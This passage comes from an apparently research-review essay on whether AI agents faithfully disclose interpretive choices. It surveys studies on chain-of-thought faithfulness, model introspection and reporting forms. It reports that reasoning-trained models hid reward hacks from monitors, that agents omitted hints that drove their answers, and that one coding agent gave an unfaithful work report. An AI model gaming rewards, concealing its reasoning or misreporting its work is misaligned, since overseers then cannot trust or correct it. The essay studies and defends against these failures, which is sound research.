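Suppose the reasoning mentions the invitation as a reason in 35 of the 70 runs. The evaluator can then only put bounds on the acknowledgement rate. If those 35 include all 20 of the other runs, they include only 15 of the 50, and the rate is 30%. If they include none of the other runs, the rate is 35 of 50, or 70%. She can narrow this range by picking a reading that the agent rarely chooses without the cue.

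She should record separately whether the reasoning names both quarters, whether it mentions the invitation, and whether the final report marks the choice. An agent that reports "I used the fiscal quarter, but you may have meant the calendar quarter" has correctly marked its choice even if it never mentions the invitation, because the mark concerns what the instructions permitted. The hint test examines what caused the action, which matters more when the agent labels its choice "inferred" and so has to name its evidence. If it cites the company's reporting habits when it chose because of the party invitation, the manager will check the wrong thing.

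Young's results are only a rough guide to what such a test would find, because they come from multiple-choice questions. An agent on a long task has more chances to mention a cue, but also more chances to give a plausible reason that leaves it out.

### Can reasoning be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning should not be called unfaithful just because it omits a hint. Any short explanation must leave out some of what influenced the answer, but it may still be accurate about what it includes.

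They first reproduced the usual result. In three small models, at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. They then tested whether this silent reasoning had affected the answer, in three ways:

- **Replacing it:** they swapped the whole reasoning for three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% of cases in one test of larger models.
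- **Unlearning a step:** they altered the model so that it unlearned one reasoning step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the cases suitable for this test contained a step whose removal changed the answer.
- **Transplanting it:** they took reasoning written under the hint and attached it to the original question, which had no hint.

The third test is the most informative. Let *x* be the original question, *c* the reasoning the model wrote for it, and *c*ₕ the reasoning it wrote when it saw the hint. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, the indirect effect of the hint is the average of

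*p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The hint appears in neither term, so any difference must come from the reasoning. With the professor hint, the effect was statistically significant for all three small models on all three question sets. The hint had therefore shaped reasoning that never mentioned it, and that reasoning had influenced the answer. In the customer export, the party invitation might similarly lead the agent to write "this company works in fiscal quarters, so August to October", and that line might really determine the query.

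Zaman and Srivastava also make a weaker argument, based on repeated sampling. They generated many samples of reasoning per question and calculated the chance that at least one in *k* would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, this chance was close to 0.9 with 16 samples, which they take as a sign that the reasoning was merely incomplete. But if each sample had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 samples would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, and a manager who read only one sample would still miss the hint about seven times out of eight. They point out that extra samples hardly helped with two other kinds of hint, which they think counts against this explanation. However, extra samples would also hardly help if the mention rate for those hints were close to zero.

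The automated judge that looked for mentions was also poor, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. To check whether this mattered, the researchers repeated the first two tests on cases where the hint's words didn't appear in the reasoning, and reached the same conclusions.

The reply makes it hard to argue that written reasoning played no part in an answer just because it omits a hint. But the omission is still as much of a problem for a reviewer, and Zaman and Srivastava describe the hint test as a useful measure of reporting. Someone studying how a model works may be satisfied if the written steps actually contributed to the answer, but the manager also needs them to include the choice she would have wanted to make herself.

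### When the written steps control the action

Whether written steps affect the outcome seems to depend partly on how hard the task is. Jia and Mu (*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, 2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue from there. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer.

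| Model | Easy maths | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

On the easy maths problems, Gemma usually reached the right answer without commenting on the altered step. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems, Gemma got 64.5% of them wrong. The DeepSeek model, which was specially trained in reasoning, was much less likely to follow an altered step.

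The hard-reasoning figures are probably too high. Human reviewers found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of a random sample of its hard-reasoning cases, compared with 44% according to the automated labels. That was still more than the 15% they found for general knowledge and the 0% for easy maths. All three models are small, so the pattern may differ in the much larger models that companies use as agents.

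Choosing a quarter requires no difficult calculation, so the agent's written steps may have little influence over it. But an agent may correct an arithmetic error because it conflicts with the question, whereas it has no reason to correct the fiscal quarter, which is a permitted reading. The evaluator can test this by changing "July to September" to "August to October" in the reasoning, deleting everything after it, and letting the agent continue. If the agent then queries orders from 1 August, the written line controlled the action. If it still starts from 1 July, she shouldn't rely on that line to tell her what the agent did.

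Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose three more general requirements. For a prompt *P*, reasoning *C* and answer *A*, they use the same measures of uncertainty that separate doubt about a request from doubt about facts:

- **Sufficiency:** H(*A*|*C*) is low, so the reasoning nearly determines the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(*P*;*A*|*C*) is close to zero, so the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the reasoning is known.
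- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

The line "Query last quarter's orders" is insufficient because it fits both sets of dates. "Query orders from August to October" is sufficient, and it is also complete because a reader can predict the dates without seeing the request. It is necessary too if editing it changes the query. But it leaves out the calendar quarter and the invitation that led the agent to choose these dates. Reasoning can meet all three requirements without showing the reviewer that the agent had a choice.

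Jia and colleagues checked their measures on questions where a hint had changed the answer, using four language models to judge whether the hint was acknowledged. By the judges' count, Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The measures based on entropy, and those based on how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the prompt or reasoning, also ranked Qwen higher. One measure of necessity ranked DeepSeek higher. This is limited support for the measures that matched the judges, because a useless measure would have a 50% chance of ranking two models correctly.

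### Finding the step that made the choice

A reviewer who searches an agent's reasoning for the point where it chose an interpretation assumes that she will recognize that point. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* by measuring how much each reasoning step affected the model's answer. They cut the reasoning off at each step, had the model finish it 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They defined a step's importance as the probability of that answer after the step minus the probability before it.

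In one geometry problem, two steps began with "Alternatively, maybe" and suggested looking for a mistake. The first left the probability unchanged, while the second found a sign error in the position of a point and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

Language models that judged importance from the text alone did better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a model specifically for this task helped a lot with reasoning that led to wrong answers, but much less with reasoning that led to correct ones. This is a problem for a reviewer looking for interpretive choices, because the agent's reasoning will often look sound.

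The evaluator could apply the method to the line "I'll use the calendar quarter". If 25 of 50 continuations use the calendar quarter when they start just before this line, and 49 do when they start just after it, the agent made the choice in that line. If 48 do so when they start just before it, the line only stated a choice the agent had nearly settled. For reasoning with 100 steps, this requires 5,000 continuations, though she can stop each one when the agent queries the orders. She also has to run them on a copy of the company's systems so that no agent emails the real sales team.

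These probabilities show when the outcome became predictable, but the agent may have kept considering alternatives after that point. Du and colleagues found that 24% of responses from Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they tested, were likely to be correct from the first step onwards, and that turning on its thinking mode raised this share to 61%. They conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. But it may have been likely to succeed because it was about to reason well. Similarly, an agent may choose the calendar quarter in 48 of 50 runs even though it carefully considers the fiscal quarter in every run.

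### Penalising admissions

A developer who finds "I'll just guess the quarter" in an agent's reasoning may be tempted to penalise it during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) that were missing from the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

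During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The run didn't contribute to any production model, so these figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, with 11 unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, with 46 unmentioned. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions in the first run. thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* discusses an earlier OpenAI paper with a similar result, in which models under enough pressure learned to hide their intent in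 their reasoning and still hacked extensively.

However, reasoning can be incomplete even when it isn't trained directly. Young reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues studied models that had learned to exploit hints through outcome-based reinforcement learning, and found that the models mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Developers have even less reason to penalise an agent for admitting an interpretive choice than for admitting a shortcut, because the instructions permitted the choice. They can still penalise false marks, but the grader should compare the marks in the final report with the reference list and never lower the score because the agent correctly admitted a guess. The grader also shouldn't see the written reasoning, because the agent could then learn to remove its doubts from it. The reviewer would lose one of the few places where she might find a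 choice that the report left out.

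## Telling self-knowledge from reconstruction after the fact

An agent can correctly mark its choice of quarter as its own interpretation by rereading the request and the action log, as one of the manager's colleagues could. But the log doesn't show why the agent picked that quarter. If the agent adds "because most companies report by calendar quarter", it is making a claim about what caused its choice. It may be introspecting, meaning that it has some access to the processing that produced the choice. Or it may have looked at the finished work and come up with a sensible reason, as the colleague could.

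### Who needs to know the cause?

Most uses of a mark don't require introspection.

| What someone wants to do | What they need to know | Where they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the spreadsheet | Which quarter the agent used, and what else the request permitted | The request and the log |
| Check an "inferred" label | Whether the files the agent cites support its choice | The files |
| Reword the next request | Which words or files tip the agent's choice | Repeated runs with changes, or an agent that can introspect |
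| Investigate a missing mark | Whether the agent considered the other reading | The written reasoning if it mentions this, or an agent that can introspect |

The manager rarely needs to know the causes. They matter more to a developer who wants to change how the agent reads requests, or to an investigator who suspects that the agent concealed a choice. The clause-removal test reveals only general tendencies, but an agent that could introspect might be able to report what decided its choice in a particular run.

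### Four identical pairs of stockings

People are often wrong about what influenced their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality, and explained why. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

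Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. Someone might say they preferred a stocking for its knit rather than its place on the table, because only the knit seems a plausible reason. An agent that cites business convention to explain which quarter it chose may be doing the same thing.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual sceptical readings of the experiment are wrong about what introspection is supposed to be about. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also concede that they looked for situations in which people's reports would be wrong.

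A second experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, tested where such explanations come from. Participants read a long job application and rated the applicant on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and asked participants how much each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the application estimated how much such details would affect their own ratings. The table shows correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

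| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were right about what affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. For the other ratings, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. That rule is sound even if this experiment is weak. Each correlation compares only five averages, and a later reanalysis found signs that participants had some access to their own reasons.

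### Giving an outsider the same record

To apply the rule to an agent, the evaluator gives another model everything the agent could read, including the request, standing rules, files, log and written reasoning, and asks it to mark which actions rested on the agent's own interpretation. If the other model does as well as the agent, the agent's accuracy is no evidence of special access. The agent may still have such access, but it didn't need it to reach that accuracy.

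For ordinary marks, the agent and a separate model would probably perform about equally well, as in Xu and colleagues' coding sessions. That would help the manager, because the separate model could write the marks if the agent proved unreliable.

A test of causes is harder to set up because the evaluator has to establish the true answers first. She could plant a different irrelevant cue in each of 100 exports and use repeated runs to find out which cues change the choice. If the agent then classifies 80 cues correctly and the outsider only 60, the agent probably has information that isn't in the record. An outsider score of 79 would give no real evidence of that. The outsider should be a different model, because a second copy of the agent's model, given the same text, would reproduce much the same internal processing.

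In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) add the condition that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. A patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on him, and correctly says he has a fever doesn't meet this condition, because anyone else could have read the thermometer too.

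One study tested whether four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could report their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Whatever the actual setting, models asked to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, and models asked for a factual one reported a low temperature. Models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and neither did better than chance.

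This is a clear example of reconstruction, but it is weak evidence about whether an agent knows what decided its choice of quarter. Temperature normally takes effect after the network has computed the probability of each possible next word, so the model may have nothing internal to detect. However, whatever decides the choice of quarter often does pass through the network.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

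An outsider that doesn't know the agent's habits is at a disadvantage in such a test. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by training the outsider. They asked models about their responses to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character would be. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on correct answers about itself, and trained the outsider, the more capable GPT-4o, on the same facts about Llama.

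On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out what it would write and then reads off the property it was asked about. That would explain why the models couldn't predict features of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review. An agent's run is far longer than a film review. Self-simulation also lets a model predict what it would do without revealing why. In predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, so Llama's advantage in predicting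 itself disappeared on the question closest to what causes a choice.

Even when a model predicts its own behavior better than other models can, it may not be introspecting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) relays an objection from Song and others that models generally predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself. It also describes a test in which Laine and colleagues gave models situations where two rules applied equally well and asked which rule they would follow. This resembles choosing between interpretations of an instruction, and all the models did only slightly better than chance.

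For marks, these results suggest that an agent might know that both quarters fit the request but be unable to predict which one it will use. After running the query, it can check which one it used.

### Reporting what weighed in a decision

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested models' reports about the causes of their choices more directly. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character had random weights, from −100 to +100, for five features such as ceiling height. The training data included 50 example choices per character but not the weights.

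The researchers inferred each model's actual weights from new choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature. The model couldn't look back at its choices, and it couldn't guess the weights from common sense because they were random. The table shows the correlations between reported and actual weights.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses by the original model, before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
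| Reports by the model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice in reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports about choices it had no training on | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after practice in reporting weights | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The highest correlation in comparable studies of people is about 0.80. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, so they give some information about the models' preferences but are not accurate enough for a user to rely on any one reported weight.

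The last two rows are the most relevant to agents, because nobody trained the agent to prefer calendar quarters for this export. They are also the hardest to interpret. A model's ordinary preferences tend to follow common sense, so it can describe them fairly well by saying what most people would want, as an outsider could. Using random weights ruled out this explanation only for the choices the researchers had trained.

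Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to have shown introspection. Training a model to prefer high ceilings may also have trained it to say that it prefers them. The weights describe lasting preferences rather than events in one run. At best, an agent with this ability could say that it usually favours old exports over general convention, which would help a developer but wouldn't establish what happened in a particular run.

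### Cues that anyone could read

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that several reported successes at introspection have simpler explanations. In one kind of study, researchers sort sentences into two groups by the activity they produce inside a model, then show the model some examples and ask it to sort new ones. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only the input words, and these did at least as well as the model. When the team instead used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common answer.

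Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which Lindsey added a pattern representing some concept to a Claude model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude sometimes did. They couldn't test that model, but two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, behaved similarly. They then tried ordinary prompts, such as one telling the model that it was obsessed with the concept, and both models often reported these as tampering with their internal activity. Even when given the option of answering that the manipulation was in the text, the models failed to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart, so they may have noticed only that something was odd.

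Marks need similar controls. To catch an agent that marks "last quarter" out of habit, the evaluator can show another model only the request, without the log, and ask it to predict the agent's marks. If the other model predicts them correctly, the marks provide little information about that run. The evaluator can also include runs in which the instructions leave nothing open but something unusual happens, such as a database failing twice before it responds. An agent that adds marks in these runs too is reacting to trouble instead of to its own choices.

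Singh and colleagues also hold that real introspection requires the model to represent its own internal state, not just react to it reliably. That distinction matters to the study of minds, but an agent that reacted reliably could be enough for the manager.

### Looking for the link inside the model

If researchers can't tell introspection from a good guess by behaviour alone, they can check whether the report and the decision depend on the same internal processing. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the fictional-character experiment with open models, whose internals they could examine.

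Early in training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already made choices that correlated 0.82 with the intended preference weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights. The learned preferences had also moved to earlier layers of the network, where the parts that turn information into words could perhaps use them.

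The researchers then estimated how much each of the newly trained parts contributed to the model's choices and to its reports. The average similarity between these two sets of contributions was 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate ones. Measuring this similarity could let a developer test whether a report is trustworthy without knowing the right answer. But all the accurate models were built on the later version and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the difference may partly reflect the extra training.

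If agents behave like this, an update could change which quarter an agent prefers long before the agent can describe the change. A developer who tested the agent's explanations before the update would need to test them again.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how training on correct reports can go wrong. The researchers trained small models to report internal signals, such as the activity of a single artificial neuron. After ordinary training, the reports were accurate on normal text. But when the researchers overwrote a signal with another value, the reports often did not reflect the new value, especially for signals late in the network. The models had learned to estimate the value from other clues, a problem the researchers call causal bypass.

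Including overwritten values in the training largely fixed this. But the ability didn't carry over to neurons or layers left out of the training, and reporting on one neuron is very different from reporting the reason for choosing a quarter.

An evaluator can use the same idea without access to the model's internals. After the agent has exported data for the calendar quarter, July to September, she can replace the query and its results in the agent's record with those from a run that used the fiscal quarter, August to October, then ask for the final report. If the agent still reports the calendar quarter, it may be describing what it usually does. If it reports the fiscal quarter, it is reading the record, which is what the manager needs. If it also confidently explains why it chose the fiscal quarter, it is giving a reason for a choice it didn't make.

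### Training a model to explain itself

Developers can also train a model on questions about what caused its answers. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B how its answer would change if part of the input, such as a hint, were removed, which amounts to predicting the result of a clause-removal test. They found the right answers by running the original model with and without the hint, and trained the model on those answers while discouraging other changes in its behaviour.

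The trained model's behaviour still shifted a little, so some of the training answers became wrong. In those cases, its explanations usually matched its new behaviour rather than the training answers: 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusing requests. When the researchers let its behaviour drift freely, the explanations matched the old behaviour better. Internal changes that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model that had drifted freely.

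A developer could use the same method to train an agent on questions such as "Which quarter would you have used without the party invitation?" The results suggest she wouldn't need new training answers after every small update. But her question already names the invitation, while an agent writing its final report has to work out which of the hundreds of things it read affected its choice.

Researchers disagree about whether such training draws on information that only the model itself can access. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B learned to describe its own internal features better than Qwen3-8B or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B learned to describe them. However, the closely related Llama-3-8B described them about as well, which fits Song's point about similarity. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026)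 found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour better than explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer.

By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict both their own behaviour and each other's on everyday prompts. Training greatly improved their predictions, but each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. The outside models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* had no such training, so their disadvantage may have come from not knowing the other model's habits. Everyday prompts are also closer to an agent's work than internal features are. If the result holds for agents, training would improve their explanations, but a separate model trained on their runs could explain their actions equally well.

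### Do stated assumptions drive behaviour?

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied what a model assumes a user wants, which is close to an interpretive choice. Someone who asks "Was I in the wrong?" may want an honest judgment or reassurance. The researchers had models rate nine such assumptions about each user, including how strongly the user was seeking validation.

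They then trained probes to predict these ratings from the internal activity of two Llama models, and used them to strengthen or weaken each assumption as the models wrote their responses. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted emotional support, for instance, generally made the responses more validating. They expected strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity to make the responses less evasive, but it made them more evasive.

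So the stated assumptions correspond to something that affects behaviour, though Cheng and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that any single internal state is "the assumption". The correspondence also isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because many of the ratings came from GPT-4o and Gemini, and probes could predict those from Llama's internal activity too. Another model's description of what the user seemed to want was therefore useful for steering Llama.

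This suggests that a mark such as "I assumed you meant the calendar quarter" could identify a real influence on the agent's query even if the agent only inferred it from the request. An evaluator with access to the model's internals could check by weakening that assumption and seeing whether the agent switches to August. She should collect the statement after the run, because asking for it beforehand can change what the agent does. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, asking models to state their assumptions before responding could make their responses more sycophantic.

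## Getting agents to mark their choices more reliably

A developer who wants an agent to mark its choices more reliably can start by asking for this in the agent's standing rules, which takes a few lines of text. Changing when the agent discloses its choices takes more design work. Adding a second model makes every run more expensive, and retraining the agent is usually the most expensive option.

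### What developers already tell their agents

The February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, includes the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (TheZvi, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) also tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, such as deleting all of a user's files after being told to "clean up my desktop". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

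OpenAI's advice on prompting has shifted with its models. jc-aiwiki's *OpenAI GPT-5 Prompting Guide* summarises a prompt that told GPT-5 to pick the most reasonable assumption, proceed and document it. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, is more likely to ask when the answer could materially change the result, and so may stop when the user expected it to carry on. OpenAI says that if the user doesn't reply, the model proceeds on reasonable assumptions where appropriate but waits for input on important decisions. The trade-press site KOCPC recommends listing what the agent may assume and what it must confirm, because a general ban on questions is too blunt. The manager could let the agent choose the columns but require it to confirm any recipients outside the company.

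A rule to state or document assumptions doesn't by itself make the agent name the alternative.

### A reporting form

A form can require the agent to state the alternative and the other details a reader needs. Here it is filled in for the customer export, with the most serious choice first.

| Action | Open point | Reading chosen | Alternative | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed the file | Which sales list to use | The wider list | The in-house list | Outside contractors have the file |
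| Added revenue | Which columns to include | Names, emails and revenue | Names and emails only | Every recipient can see revenue |
| Selected orders from 1 July to 30 September | Meaning of "last quarter" | Calendar quarter | Fiscal quarter, August to October | The file includes July and omits October |
| Selected customers with an order | Meaning of "active" | Ordered in the quarter | Has an open account | Customers with no recent order are missing |

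The "alternative" column matters most, because rejected options were among the most common omissions in agents' reports. Wu's comparison of prompts also supports a structured request for alternatives over a plain request for assumptions. The "consequence" column discourages agents from marking trivial choices, such as a font, because they would struggle to name a consequence the manager would care about. The harness could fill in the "action" column from the log, which would stop the agent from reporting the fiscal quarter when its query used the calendar quarter.

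The form needn't make reports much longer. Xu and colleagues showed that rewriting reports at about the same length could make them more informative. An agent that never noticed the second mailing list will still leave that row out, and an agent may invent an entry to fill an empty table. The form should accept "no interpretive choices" as an answer, and the developer should test it on requests that leave nothing to interpret as well as on those that do. No study seems to have tested a form like this. The planned experiment in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* will test a narrower rule about listing new software libraries.

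### Asking before, during or after the work

Even a perfect final report comes too late to stop the email to the contractors. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly missing information loses its value. They removed a detail from each task and supplied it at a fixed point in the run, without the agent having to ask. This separates the effect of timing from the agent's ability to notice the gap.

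The table shows their results on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of fairly short tasks that use online tools. A "goal" is what the agent should produce, and an "input" is the data it should use. Each score is the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| When the agent got the missing detail | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 |
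| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Agents that got an early answer about the goal scored nearly as well as those given a complete request, but most of that benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the run. Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information keeps its value until about halfway, but the figures hardly support this, because at 30% such information improved the score by only 0.03 out of a possible 0.24. They also state that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but on their software tasks, supplying a missing constraint at 90% still raised the score from 0.56 to 0.68. Some groups were very small, so the general decline is more reliable than any exact deadline.

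In a separate test of 300 sessions, the agents could ask for the missing detail. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. By then, an answer about the goal would have lost most of its value.

Asking everything at the start misses gaps that appear only during the work, such as the two mailing lists. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, addressed this by having one agent write code while another looked for missing information. On a version of SWE-bench Verified with incomplete task descriptions, this arrangement solved 69.4% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs.

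*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises further results from the study's June revision. Claude solved 54.8% of the tasks without asking any questions and 70.4% when given complete descriptions. The two-agent system asked 41.8% of its questions early in the run and 43.4% in the middle, while the single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late.

The two-agent system also chose fairly well when to ask. On the 31.2% of tasks where it asked nothing, it solved 76.9%, about the same as the 77.6% that Claude solved when it couldn't ask. On the other tasks, the figures imply that asking raised the success rate from about 44% to 66%. With Kimi K2.6 instead of Claude, the system also solved 69.4% of the tasks, but it interrupted the user much more often. It asked on 87% of tasks and averaged 8.71 questions per task, while Claude averaged 3.06 on the tasks where it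 asked.

### Why one instruction doesn't suit every agent

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much instructions could influence when coding agents ask questions. It comes from Scale, a company that evaluates AI systems, and uses tasks from Scale's HiL-Bench. Agents solve 80% to 90% of these tasks within three attempts when they have complete information. When information was missing and the agents ran with default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%.

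The researchers then wrote detailed guidance on when to ask, reinforced it in the system prompt and gave both agents an additional tool for asking. Codex rose to 53%, but Claude Code reached only 15%. Two changes to the guidance show how differently the agents responded:

- **Removing an excuse:** the original guidance let agents skip a question if they thought the code contained the answer. Removing this permission helped Claude Code but made no difference to Codex, which was already asking about as much as it was going to.
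- **Demanding questions:** telling agents that they must ask, and would fail if they didn't, raised Codex's average from 0.5 to 4.7 questions. Claude Code's average rose by only 0.9.

A developer who copies marking instructions from one agent to another should therefore test them again. The stricter guidance also has a drawback when used for marking: it ruled out even answers implied by the code, which would turn sound inferences into questions. If the shared folder held six fiscal-quarter exports, the manager would rather see "inferred from your previous exports" than answer a question about them. Since every task was missing something, the success rates don't measure how often the tuned agents would bother someone whose request was complete.

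An agent can also record its choices as it works, without stopping to ask. Matsnev's prompt has agents rate how underspecified the request is at each step and explain each rating, and it carries the explanations into later steps. A developer could save these explanations as a running list for the final report, so the agent doesn't have to search thousands of tool calls for four choices.

### A second model that reads the record

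If the agent's own marks remain poor, a second model can list the choices instead. Sidecar, a browser extension described in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), does this while the agent works. It reads the conversation, the agent's visible reasoning and the work so far, then shows short cards on decisions that the user's prompt didn't specify. When a user asks for a potluck-planning app, for example, one card covers the agent's choice of formula for the number of dishes. The user can open the card to see the relevant code.

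Developers can choose, test and train a separate model independently of the agent, so training that rewards the agent for finishing tasks doesn't shape the separate model's reports. The separate model can also be small and fast. Sidecar uses a lightweight Gemini model, which took a median of 1.46 seconds to produce text during the study.

But the second model can identify only choices that are evident from the record. In web-design tasks, Sidecar had access to the agent's reasoning and code, but in video tasks it had much less of the reasoning and only the finished clips. No record will contain an interpretation that the agent considered but never wrote down. The second model may also share the agent's default assumptions, and it has no access to what the manager told colleagues in person.

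*CONTRA* (2026) suggests a way to make the list more complete without giving the user too many items. Its method generates a broad set of possible questions, then keeps only those whose answers affect the program's behaviour. Limited to five questions per task, it achieved a higher F1 score than three other methods, including the one from *Ask or Assume?*, with all four models tested. An agent could mark its choices in the same way, by searching widely for points the instructions left open and then checking that each one made a difference.

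A second model can also check the agent's report before the user sees it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) proposes checking each claim against the record. In one of its cases, an agent used a mock client to test whether a plugin would start. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. A check could have limited the report to what the test established. In the export example, a check could compare "sent to the in-house list" with the address the agent used. How such checks affect users' decisions remains untested.

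### Training agents to disclose

Instructions and checkers leave the agent itself unchanged. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model to write reasoning from which another model can predict its behaviour. The method builds on the hint test:

1. Run the model on a question with and without a cue, and record both answers.
2. Give a second model, the simulator, the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue. Ask it to predict the answer without the cue.
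3. If the simulator is wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence correctly, trying up to ten times.
4. Train the model to produce reasoning that led to correct predictions and avoid reasoning that led to wrong ones, then repeat the process.

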